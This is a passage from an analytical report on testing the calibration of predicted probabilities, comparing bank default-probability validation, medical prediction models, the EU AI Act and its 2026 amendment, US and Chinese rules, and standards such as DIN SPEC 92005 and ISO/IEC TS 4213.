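where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and y measures how bad the year is, with 0 for a typical year and 1.645 for the worst one in twenty. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* uses a correlation of 5% as an illustration. With a PD of 1%, the expected default rate is then 0.85% in a typical year and 2.2% in a one-in-twenty bad year. The table applies this to the 1,000 borrowers.

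| | Independent defaults | 5% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 16 or more defaults when the true PD is 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Defaults needed to keep false alarms near 5% | 16 | 24 |
| Chance of reaching that number when the true PD is 2% | 85% | 31% |

A supervisor who ignored the 5% correlation would raise false alarms almost four times as often as intended, while one who allowed for it would usually miss a probability of default that was half what it should be. A 5% correlation is low for corporate loans, for which the Basel capital formula mostly uses 12% to 24%.

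Adding more borrowers doesn't solve the problem, because they all live through the same economy. Even with millions of borrowers, the default rate in this example would vary from year to year with a standard deviation of about 0.64 percentage points. Only adding more years helps, and it helps slowly. An average over ten unrelated years would still have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and real years are not unrelated, since recessions often last longer than a year.

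The same arithmetic applies to AI systems whose errors share a cause. If a language model gets one tax rule wrong, a thousand questions about that rule are closer to one test case than to a thousand. The sample sizes given earlier assume independent cases, so they would be far too small for such a test.

### What surrounds the test

The European Central Bank acknowledges the limits of statistical tests, particularly on small samples, and doesn't let any single test decide whether a model is acceptable. Under its current guide, banks must set thresholds for several checks, including one that compares predicted probabilities of default with actual defaults, and investigate when a result crosses a threshold. They repeat the main checks every year and fully validate important models at least every three years.

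In the guide, the ECB also cautions against treating a non-significant result as proof of calibration, because a lack of statistical evidence that a PD differs from the long-run default rate does not show that there is no material difference. Banks must also look for patterns across grades. If several neighbouring grades all have more defaults than stated, the ECB regards the deviation as systematic even if no single gap is significant. If chance alone determined the direction of each gap, seven grades in a row would all have more defaults than stated only once in 128 times.

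One part of the reporting system works like a tolerance, although it is not a limit on calibration error. The bank's validators rate each model on a four-point scale. They report a major deficiency if the model's errors could change the bank's risk-weighted exposures, the figure that determines its capital, by 5% to 10%, and a severe one if the change could be 10% or more. The same error in a PD may be severe in the grade that holds most of the loans but hardly matter in a tiny grade. The tolerance therefore depends on the harm an error does, which an average such as ECE does not measure.

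The people who validate a model need independence and data. The ECB expects them to have their own access to the bank's databases and to record their work so that outside experts can verify it. Large banks must also send the supervisor at least the validation results for every approved model (ECB, *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form*, 2024).

In the guide's section on machine learning, the ECB expects banks to test models on data from later periods as well as on cases left out of training, and to check complex models more often. If a model updates itself, the bank must prevent material changes from taking effect automatically and watch whether many small changes add up to a material one. Banks must also give staff clear guidelines for deciding whether a borrower is "unlikely to pay", which counts as a default, and regularly check that different people apply the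 label in the same way.

### US guidance on outcomes

American supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. If the gap repeatedly exceeds the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Under the guidance, validation generally comes before first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank adds controls. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not get its code or data, but the agencies still consider it sound practice to validate the model and monitor its outcomes.

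The guidance leaves far more to the banks than the European rules do, because it prescribes no calibration test and no tolerance. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Ordinary statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered. A US bank that replaced its credit model with a chatbot would therefore move from a system with established outcome checks to one outside the guidance, although the agencies would still expect the bank to choose suitable controls. KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

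### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers often summarise calibration with two numbers instead of ECE. They take a model's stated probabilities for a set of patients whose outcomes are known and fit the equation

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the stated probability

The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted noise in its training data. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, patients with a stated risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a stated risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too cautious.

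To find the calibration intercept, researchers fix b at 1 and fit only a. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overstates risk on average. In the earlier example, where a classifier moved from a population with 50% disease to one with 10%, the correct odds were a ninth of the stated odds for every patient. The slope was therefore still 1, and the intercept was the natural logarithm of 1/9, about −2.2. From these two figures, a hospital could conclude that the ranking still works and that a single correction would fix every probability, whereas ECE would show only that the probabilities were wrong.

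The slope can also reveal one kind of program that passes a calibration test without distinguishing sicker patients from healthier ones. A program that gives every patient the average risk of 4%, plus or minus a small random amount, has an ECE close to zero. Its slope is also close to zero, because patients with higher scores are no sicker than the others. (If every patient gets exactly 4%, the slope can't be calculated.) But a program that uses only age and states the right risk for each age group still has a perfect slope.

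A model can have an ideal intercept and slope and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives a third of its patients a risk of 20%, a third 50% and a third 80%, and the true rates are 25%, 40% and 85%. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the ECE is 0.067. Statisticians call an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 "weak calibration" and recommend plotting the calibration curve as well.

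Rare outcomes need large samples here too. If 100 patients in a test have the disease, the margin of error on the ratio of actual to predicted cases is about 20% either way. At a prevalence of 4%, finding those 100 takes about 2,500 patients.

### Reporting guidelines and medical devices

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it state how they measured performance (calibration is one of the listed examples) and report results with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. It sets no limit on calibration error, so an article that reports very poor calibration can still comply fully.

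PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is for people who judge such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer considers whether the study measured performance appropriately, and a study that reports only how well a model ranks patients would leave calibration unexamined. The tool rates the quality of the evidence, so a study with a low risk of bias can still find that a model is poorly calibrated. Neither document binds a company that sells a model without publishing a study, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had tested it.

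In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including those that use AI, may be sold. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what developers should submit and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are nonbinding. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, for documents it intends to publish if resources permit.

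A confidence interval in such a submission can't replace a calibration result. A company could report that its device detects 92% of cases, with an interval from 89% to 94%, even if the device's stated probabilities were badly miscalibrated.

### The QUMPHY comparison

QUMPHY is a European metrology project on the uncertainty of machine learning in medicine. It works with photoplethysmography, in which a smartwatch or finger clip records the pulse by shining light through the skin. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification for one prototypical machine learning* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating the uncertainty of two neural networks on two tasks, detecting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and estimating blood pressure.

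No method was best overall. On atrial fibrillation, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.048, from a network recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve. The same type of network had an ECE of 0.122 with the simplest method. None of the methods would have met a tolerance of 0.03.

The researchers also calculated ECE separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation, and found much worse results. For the method with an overall ECE of 0.048, the figures were 0.338 and 0.229. QUMPHY concludes that the methods favour overall calibration at the expense of calibration within each class. But sorting cases by the true answer creates gaps even for a perfectly calibrated system, whenever its confidence is below 100%. If such a system predicts "no fibrillation" with 70% confidence for 100 recordings, it will be correct for about 70 of them. Its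 accuracy is 100% among those 70, which is 30 points above its confidence, and 0% among the other 30, which is 70 points below. A fair test has to group recordings by features known beforehand, such as age.

The test set also provides less evidence than 15,377 independent recordings would. Its recordings come from 24 people, and all the recordings without fibrillation come from only five. Recordings from one person are correlated because they involve the same heart, wrist and way of wearing the device, just as loan defaults are correlated because borrowers share an economy.

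In one version of the blood pressure task, the same 1,293 surgical patients supplied the data for training, recalibration and testing. In the other, the 144 test patients were new to the system. The researchers measured coverage, which is how often the predicted ranges contained the true value, against a target of about 68%. For systolic pressure, conformal prediction on the larger network had 68% coverage with familiar patients but only 59% with new ones. Recalibration could also reduce coverage for new patients. Temperature scaling lowered it from 68% to 63% for a group of networks averaged together.

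QUMPHY suggests that the recalibration data may not have resembled the test data, and it draws no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients. The recalibration data for that task came from only 45 people, who provided 16,200 recordings. For a device that will be used on new patients, the number of people matters more than the number of recordings, and 45 is very few. A manufacturer that reported only the first version of the test would have reported an excellent result that did not apply to its customers.

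### What a general-purpose model lacks

A bank can test its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) because default is a defined event. EU rules count a borrower as in default after 90 days without paying a material debt, or earlier if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. The second criterion involves judgment, so the ECB wants banks to check how staff apply it, but everyone is judging the same question. A general-purpose language model may write a contract, explain a rash and fix a program. Each task needs its own definition of a correct answer, and specialists would not agree on one for some tasks.

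The bank also collects outcomes at almost no cost. It has to record missed payments anyway, so a year later it can check its prediction for every borrower. Hospitals similarly record deaths and readmissions, but specialists must read the retinal scans to label them. The company behind a chatbot rarely learns whether the model identified a user's rash correctly.

A bank can also use old outcomes to check a new credit model's calibration before deployment. For example, it can apply the model to its borrowers of 2015 and compare the predictions with the defaults of the following year. This works because whether those people repaid didn't depend on a model that didn't exist yet. The bank can't check the model on applicants it turned down, since it never learned whether they would have repaid. Old questions are as useful for testing a new language model only if they have fixed answers.

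Both fields also have many comparable cases. A bank's credit grade puts hundreds or thousands of similar borrowers under one stated probability of default, and each year brings a new set of cases. Banks have trouble checking that probability when cases are scarce. A grade with 100 borrowers and a 0.1% annual probability of default will average about one default every ten years, and the ECB tells banks to compare such portfolios with outside data. A chatbot may state 90% confidence on both a spelling question and a question about drug doses, and the mix of questions changes with its users.

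A supervisor's access to the probabilities it checks depends more on law than on statistics. The ECB requires banks to estimate a probability of default for every borrower, receives the test results every year, and can withhold permission to use a model. A language model can answer without stating any confidence, which leaves an assessor no probability to test.

These gaps are much smaller when a company uses a general-purpose model for one narrow, repeated job. If an insurer has a language model estimate the chance that each claim will need a second payment, the event is defined, the accounts record the outcome, and the insurer can test the model on thousands of past claims before deploying it. The insurer could already run the Jeffreys test on those claims, but the results would not show whether the same model's confidence in its medical advice is calibrated.

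## What AI laws require

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or China sets a limit on calibration error. None of them generally requires companies to compare an AI system's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, as European banks must do with their default probabilities. The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest, because it requires some companies to declare how accurate their systems are and to help users interpret the results. It is debatable whether those duties cover calibration.

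### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment. The retinal system would probably fall under Annex I. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

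Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a provider must make its system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must give "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. The article mentions neither calibration nor uncertainty. But a doctor who sees a score of 80% can't interpret it without knowing how many patients with that score have the disease, so the article could be read as requiring providers to report calibration.

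Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able "to correctly interpret" its output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Calibrated confidence would help with both, but these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might instead meet them with training material or a tool that highlights the suspicious part of a scan.

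Article 15, the central provision, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and keep it throughout their lifecycle. The instructions must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". The article lists no metrics and sets no figure for an appropriate level.

The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Under Annex IV, this includes the metrics used, signed and dated test reports, the accuracy for groups the system is meant for, and "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". The last item helps an assessor because a provider that reports only accuracy for a system that outputs probabilities has to explain why. Small and medium-sized companies may instead fill in a simplified form, where the explanation may be shorter.

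| Provision | Subject | Calibration or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Information for deployers | Not named, could be inferred |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | Not named, could be inferred |
| Article 15 | Accuracy and declared metrics | Not named, could be inferred |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation | Not named, could be inferred |
| Article 43 | Who assesses conformity | Absent |
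| Article 72 | Monitoring after release | Not named, could be inferred only if Article 15 covers calibration |

### Do "relevant accuracy metrics" include calibration?

The argument that they do starts from the word "relevant". A metric is relevant if it measures the output that the deployer acts on. When a credit model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default, the share of applicants it classifies correctly at some cutoff doesn't show whether 12% is correct. Articles 13 and 14 support this reading, since both are about interpreting outputs. Recital 74 also supports it, because it urges providers to describe expected performance without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A company that displays percentages it knows are 20 points too high would have trouble meeting that standard by declaring an accuracy of 94%.

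The provider can reply that the Act lets it choose the metrics. Article 15 mentions "accuracy" separately from "any other relevant performance metrics", and the duty to declare covers only accuracy metrics. On that reading, calibration is one of the other metrics, so the provider doesn't have to declare it. Recital 74 refers to declaring "performance metrics" in general, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself.

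Spain's AI supervision agency largely sides with the provider. In its non-binding guide to accuracy, AESIA (2025) lets the provider choose the metrics, which the provider must relate to the system's purpose and risks. The agency's list of suggested metrics, which it describes as incomplete, contains no measure of calibration. "Well calibration" appears only in a separate list of fairness criteria. AESIA does tell providers to document a model's uncertainty, and adds that outputs should "ideally" come with a measure of it.

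In one of the guide's examples, a hypothetical system estimates the probability that a report to the authorities is false, and the provider chooses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as an accuracy metric. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the system doubled every probability, turning 20% into 40% and 40% into 80%. Officials might then dismiss a report that deserved an investigation. In another example, a system for promoting employees combines several models and uses their answers to give a confidence value, but AESIA does not ask the provider to check that value against outcomes.

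The case for including calibration is therefore strong when people act on the probability, as in lending, and weak when a system gives only a category. These articles do not require a system to state its confidence, so a company that expects a poor calibration result could weaken that case by replacing "80%" with "refer to a specialist".

A provider that lost the argument would still only have to declare its calibration error. It could report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20, and an authority that objected would have to show that this was not "appropriate". The Act supplies a rough declared population through the system's intended purpose and the groups it is meant for. But it does not specify a confidence signal, a tolerance, a level of statistical confidence or a rule for deciding which outputs were correct.

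### Who checks, and what happens after release

For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system without involving an outside body. A company that decided calibration was irrelevant would therefore also decide whether its explanation was good enough, and an outsider might see that explanation only if an authority asked for the documents. The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or official specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that governments have approved to carry out these assessments.

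AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure in that product's own law and must also meet the Act's accuracy and transparency requirements. For the retinal system, the notified body that examines medical devices would probably be the first outsider able to request a reliability diagram. However, the European Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products whose own laws already provide equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

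A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this mainly as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If calibration isn't part of compliance, a provider's update could make the system more accurate but badly overconfident without requiring a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are also exempt.

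Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The purpose is to check that the system still complies with the earlier articles, so the duty covers calibration only if those articles do. Article 72 doesn't require a random sample of labelled cases, which an operator would need to detect a change in the definition of a disease. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It could suggest regular calibration checks there without a change in the law, although providers wouldn't have to use the template.

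### The 2026 amendment

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did so mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

| Systems | High-risk requirements apply from |
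|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The postponement covers Articles 13 to 15 and the documentation in Annex IV. Articles 43 and 72 are not postponed, but they have little effect until there are requirements against which to assess and monitor systems. The legislators did not change the wording of Articles 13 to 15, so they added no mention of calibration.

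Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without declaring any metric. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying.

Some of the amendments would make calibration easier to test. Providers of AI in most regulated products, as well as providers of Annex III systems, may now test their systems in real conditions before release, subject to safeguards. A developer could use such a trial to collect labelled cases from the declared population. The amended Act also allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An assessor who suspects that a system is overconfident for one ethnic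 group needs this information. But the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a test the following year may have to start with new records.

The amendment also strengthens the position of companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model. The model's supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access these companies need to comply. Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities for some commercial models. A company building a hiring tool could use this provision to demand such probabilities if it can show that it needs them to comply.

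### European standards and the missing accuracy text

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already included accuracy among the subjects. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must describe its own solution in detail.

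The standard that matters most here is prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Many documents still refer to its Part 2 as the text on accuracy. AESIA's guide does so, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a Part 2 on "Accuracy and robustness" whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The committee has since divided the series differently:

| Part | Subject | Stage |
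|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft published 5 June 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published 7 August 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

These entries come from DIN, the German standards body. *AI trustworthiness framework* is DIN's project page for Part 4, and DIN also publishes the tables of contents for Parts 1 and 3. DIN is partway through changing the entry for Part 2, which still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" but a summary that describes a standard on transparency.

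The project for the accuracy standard therefore started 16 months before the Annex III duties begin, and four of those months have passed. The committee may be able to reuse text from the old Part 2, but it still has to finish a draft, consult on it and approve it. The Commission then has to cite the approved standard.

It is unknown whether the standard will mention calibration. If it calls for providers of systems that output probabilities to report calibration error, most will probably do so to benefit from the presumption. If it offers a list of metrics to choose from, as AESIA does, a provider who picks AUROC could rely on the presumption, and the argument from Articles 13 to 15 would become much harder to win. In either case, the standard seems unlikely to set a tolerance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as containing requirements and guidance that are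 not specific to any sector, and a single limit would hardly suit both retinal scans and credit scores.

### General-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document how they tested the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also evaluate and reduce dangers to society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

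A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to rigorous evaluations of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The evaluations should measure what they claim to measure and be reproducible, and their results should hold outside the test setting. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliability among the traits that companies should consider when looking for such risks, but it does not require them to measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It tells companies to allow for uncertainty only in their own risk assessments. Companies may rely on the code to show that they comply, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity.

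In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) propose going further. They want uncertainty estimation to be a standard measure for general-purpose models and a requirement for deploying any model. They match it to the Act article by article. A confidence threshold could support risk management by separating probable errors from reliable answers. High uncertainty could point to gaps or bad labels in the training data. Confidence scores would help human overseers decide when to trust an answer and add information about individual errors that an overall accuracy figure leaves out.

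"The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act" describes how measuring a model's uncertainty can bring its provider under stricter duties, because the measurement takes extra computing power. One common method trains several copies of a model, typically five, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. If one copy takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five take 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the Act's systemic risk threshold of 10²⁵.

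This problem does not affect models that already exceed the threshold. It also matters less for methods that add little computation during training. Some run a single model many times, which adds computation mostly when people use the model. Recalibrating existing scores on a few thousand labelled cases takes very little computing power.

A more serious gap in the proposal is that an uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova assume that the estimate will give the probability that an answer is correct, but five copies trained on the same data may all agree on the same wrong answer. System C attaches a confidence to every answer, so it would satisfy a rule that only required an estimate, even though its figures are 10 to 30 points too high. The paper also describes the ideal as 100% confidence for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, which requires perfect resolution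 as well as perfect calibration. No system could achieve that on questions it can't settle. A workable rule would have to require evidence that the estimates are calibrated, and specify a test and a tolerance.

### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers safety plans for the most powerful models and the reporting of serious incidents. Neither law mentions calibration. California's law also bans false or misleading statements about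 catastrophic risk, but that ban would not cover a developer's exaggerated claims about the reliability of its model's tax advice.

Consumer-protection law covers such claims better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had built the model mainly for academic writing but advertised it for wider use.

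Texas used state law in a similar way in 2024. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company agreed in a settlement to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it advertises. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

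By the same logic, a company that advertised "when our model says 90%, it is right 90% of the time" would need test results to support the claim. The FTC might also argue that showing users a percentage implies the same claim, although a company could answer that it never promised the figure was a measured frequency. Neither agency can use these laws to make a company publish a calibration test if it has made no such claim, and they usually act after a product is on sale.

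### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their services generate. They also require checks on the accuracy of labels in training data. They don't mention calibration or require a service to state its confidence.

China does set numerical tests for other properties. A technical document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 to support the measures, tells providers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank covering prohibited or harmful content, such as threats to state security and discrimination. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On a 1,000-question test, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass about 3% of the time, and one at exactly 90% would pass about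 half the time. The test has no separate margin for chance, but it sets a minimum sample size and a pass mark in advance, while the EU AI Act sets neither for accuracy.

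## What technical standards and assurance guidance require

The EU AI Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and the one on accuracy does not yet have a draft. In the meantime, companies can use guidance from standards bodies and safety engineers. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 has a clause on calibration, but it sets no limits for safety functions. The main international document on measuring classifiers doesn't include a calibration metric.

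### Requirements, recommendations and pass marks

The drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a company must meet every requirement to claim that it follows the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company may ignore. Other sentences only describe something, such as what a metric measures.

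ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 document on measuring classifiers, contains both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Test data "shall contain no samples that overlap with training data", but evaluators only "should" report how they established the correct labels and how reliable those labels are. A company could therefore claim to follow the document without explaining who decided which answers were right.

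A document's type also determines whether it can contain requirements. International Standards and Technical Specifications (TS) can, but Technical Reports (TR) contain only information. An annex marked "informative" adds no requirements, even if the rest of the document contains them.

A requirement can prescribe a method, set a pass mark or do both. If a standard only requires testers to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten bins on at least 5,000 cases, a developer that reports an ECE of 0.20 has complied. Under a standard that only caps the ECE at 0.03, a developer could choose wide bins, which can hide errors. A pass mark therefore needs a prescribed method, although a method alone still produces results that customers can compare.

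All these documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. ISO and IEC write their standards so that the manufacturer, the customer or an independent body can check compliance. A company can therefore check its own compliance unless someone else insists on an outside check.

### DIN SPEC 92005

DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), is a free 46-page specification. A consortium wrote it at the initiative of the German engineering company IABG. In an article for IABG, *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?*, Kulaga describes its requirements and recommendations as the core of the document. The specification is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

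The requirements and recommendations fill twelve clauses over about four pages. Three consecutive clauses cover statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. The clauses on calibration and overconfidence begin and end on the same page, so neither can be longer than a few paragraphs. That is too short for a full test procedure like the one the European Central Bank gives for default probabilities.

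It makes sense to keep the three subjects apart. In the earlier road sign example, the model misread 3% of the test images, and the uncertainty wrapper gave a cautious error rate of 4%. That figure would satisfy a rule against overconfidence but not a strict two-sided calibration rule. If the developer had tested 100 images instead of 1,000, the wrapper's figure would have been much higher for the same model.

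A six-page informative annex lists common calibration metrics, methods for correcting badly calibrated estimates, and reliability diagrams. It covers both categories, such as "diseased", and numerical predictions. Kulaga mentions two typical metrics, ECE and quantile calibration error. The second is for numerical predictions. If a system gives many patients a 90% chance of having blood pressure below 140, about 90% of those patients should be below 140. Because the annex is informative, developers don't have to use any of these metrics, so two companies could both follow the specification and publish calibration figures that can't be compared.

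The specification covers machine learning in medicine, finance, language processing, self-driving vehicles and other fields, but DIN excludes the "uncertainty criteria necessary for safety functions and health protection" from its scope. Its example is a system that detects people in a hazardous area, and the exclusion also applies to assistance systems. The document therefore sets no pass mark where one would matter most. A factory could not use it to find out how well calibrated a camera must be before it may control a robot arm. The exclusion is reasonable, because a suitable limit depends on the harm an error could do.

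Another annex contains two worked examples. In the first, a drone uses a camera to find its landing pad and combines the uncertain position estimate with data from other sensors. Kulaga explains that if the uncertainty gets too high, the drone can stop the landing and hand control to a person. This works only if the drone's uncertainty rises when its position estimate gets worse. The second example is traffic sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper. Fraunhofer IESE developed that method and also provided the consortium's deputy chairman, which may explain the choice of example.

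DIN's companion document, *Requirements for AI testing tools* (DIN SPEC 92006, 2026), covers the software that runs such tests. It sets requirements for correctness, traceability, reproducibility and protection against falsified results, and describes a "card" on which a tool's maker states what the tool tests and what access to the model it needs. It lists DIN SPEC 92005 among its references, but none of its clauses is titled "Calibration". The requirements would make a calibration result more trustworthy, because an assessor could rerun the test and get the same figure. However, they apply only to the tool, and a correct tool can still show that a model is badly calibrated.

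### ISO/IEC TS 25223

ISO/IEC is at an early stage of developing an international document on the same subject, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, which will become TS 25223. It entered the work programme on 6 August 2024 and is intended to define terms, describe selected methods and their uses, and give guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty at every stage of an AI system's life.

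According to IEC's proposal for a document with the same title and scope, training data often can't represent every situation a system will meet, so the system should be able to signal when it is unsure. Researchers had developed many methods for this, but no standard reflected the state of the art. The proposal gives "the need of objectively verifiable criteria" as the reason the document contains requirements.

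That phrase closely follows the definition of a requirement in the ISO and IEC drafting rules. "The uncertainty estimates shall be suitable for their purpose" would fail the definition, because two assessors could disagree about the same system. "The developer shall report the ECE over ten equal-width bins, with the number of cases in each" would meet it, because anyone with the data could check the figure. But it contains no pass mark, so the eventual specification could fully meet its supporters' demand and still let a developer release a system with an ECE of 0.20.

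The outline in the proposal for TS 25223 doesn't mention calibration, but it matches the structure of DIN SPEC 92005 almost clause by clause, with terms in clause 3, general aspects in clause 4, applications in clause 5, methods in clause 6, requirements in clause 7 and use cases in Annex C. If the drafters also carry over the contents of DIN SPEC 92005, TS 25223 will have a short clause on calibration and a list of optional metrics.

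In June 2026, almost two years after registering the project, ISO/IEC still listed it at stage 20.00. This is the start of the preparatory stage, in which experts write a working draft before the full committee considers it. According to ISO/IEC's *Recommandations et exigences pour la quantification de l'incertitude dans les systèmes d'IA*, the French version of the record, a working group has prepared a draft. A company that needs to choose a calibration test in 2027 probably can't count on the specification being finished.

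### Measuring classifiers without measuring calibration

ISO/IEC TS 4213, the international document where a reader would most expect to find calibration, specifies how to measure a classifier's performance but does not include calibration error, the Brier score or reliability diagrams. It lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score, AUROC and about a dozen other measures, as well as speed and energy use, and sets no pass mark for any of them.

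Accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score depend only on the answers a classifier gives. Systems B and C, which give the same answers with different confidence, would score the same on all four, although C overstates its confidence by 10 to 30 points. The document also recommends tests of whether two models differ by more than chance. The McNemar test, for example, is based on the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and there are no such cases for B and C.

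One measure on the list, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions. According to the document, these are usually the shares of each label in the whole dataset, not the probabilities for a single case. If 40 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a classifier flags 40 patients, the divergence is zero, even if the classifier flags the wrong 40.

The document includes a worked example with the data that a calibration test needs. An annex lists a classifier's predicted probabilities next to the true classes and plots a ROC curve from them, the graph from which AUROC is calculated. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier correctly flags 75% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 3% of the negative ones. At a threshold of 0.3, the figures are 96% and 14%. So 21% of the positives and 11% of the negatives have a predicted probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows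 what this means for two test sets.

| | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 100 positives, 900 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negatives with a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 | 11 | 99 |
| Share that are positive | 66% | 18% |

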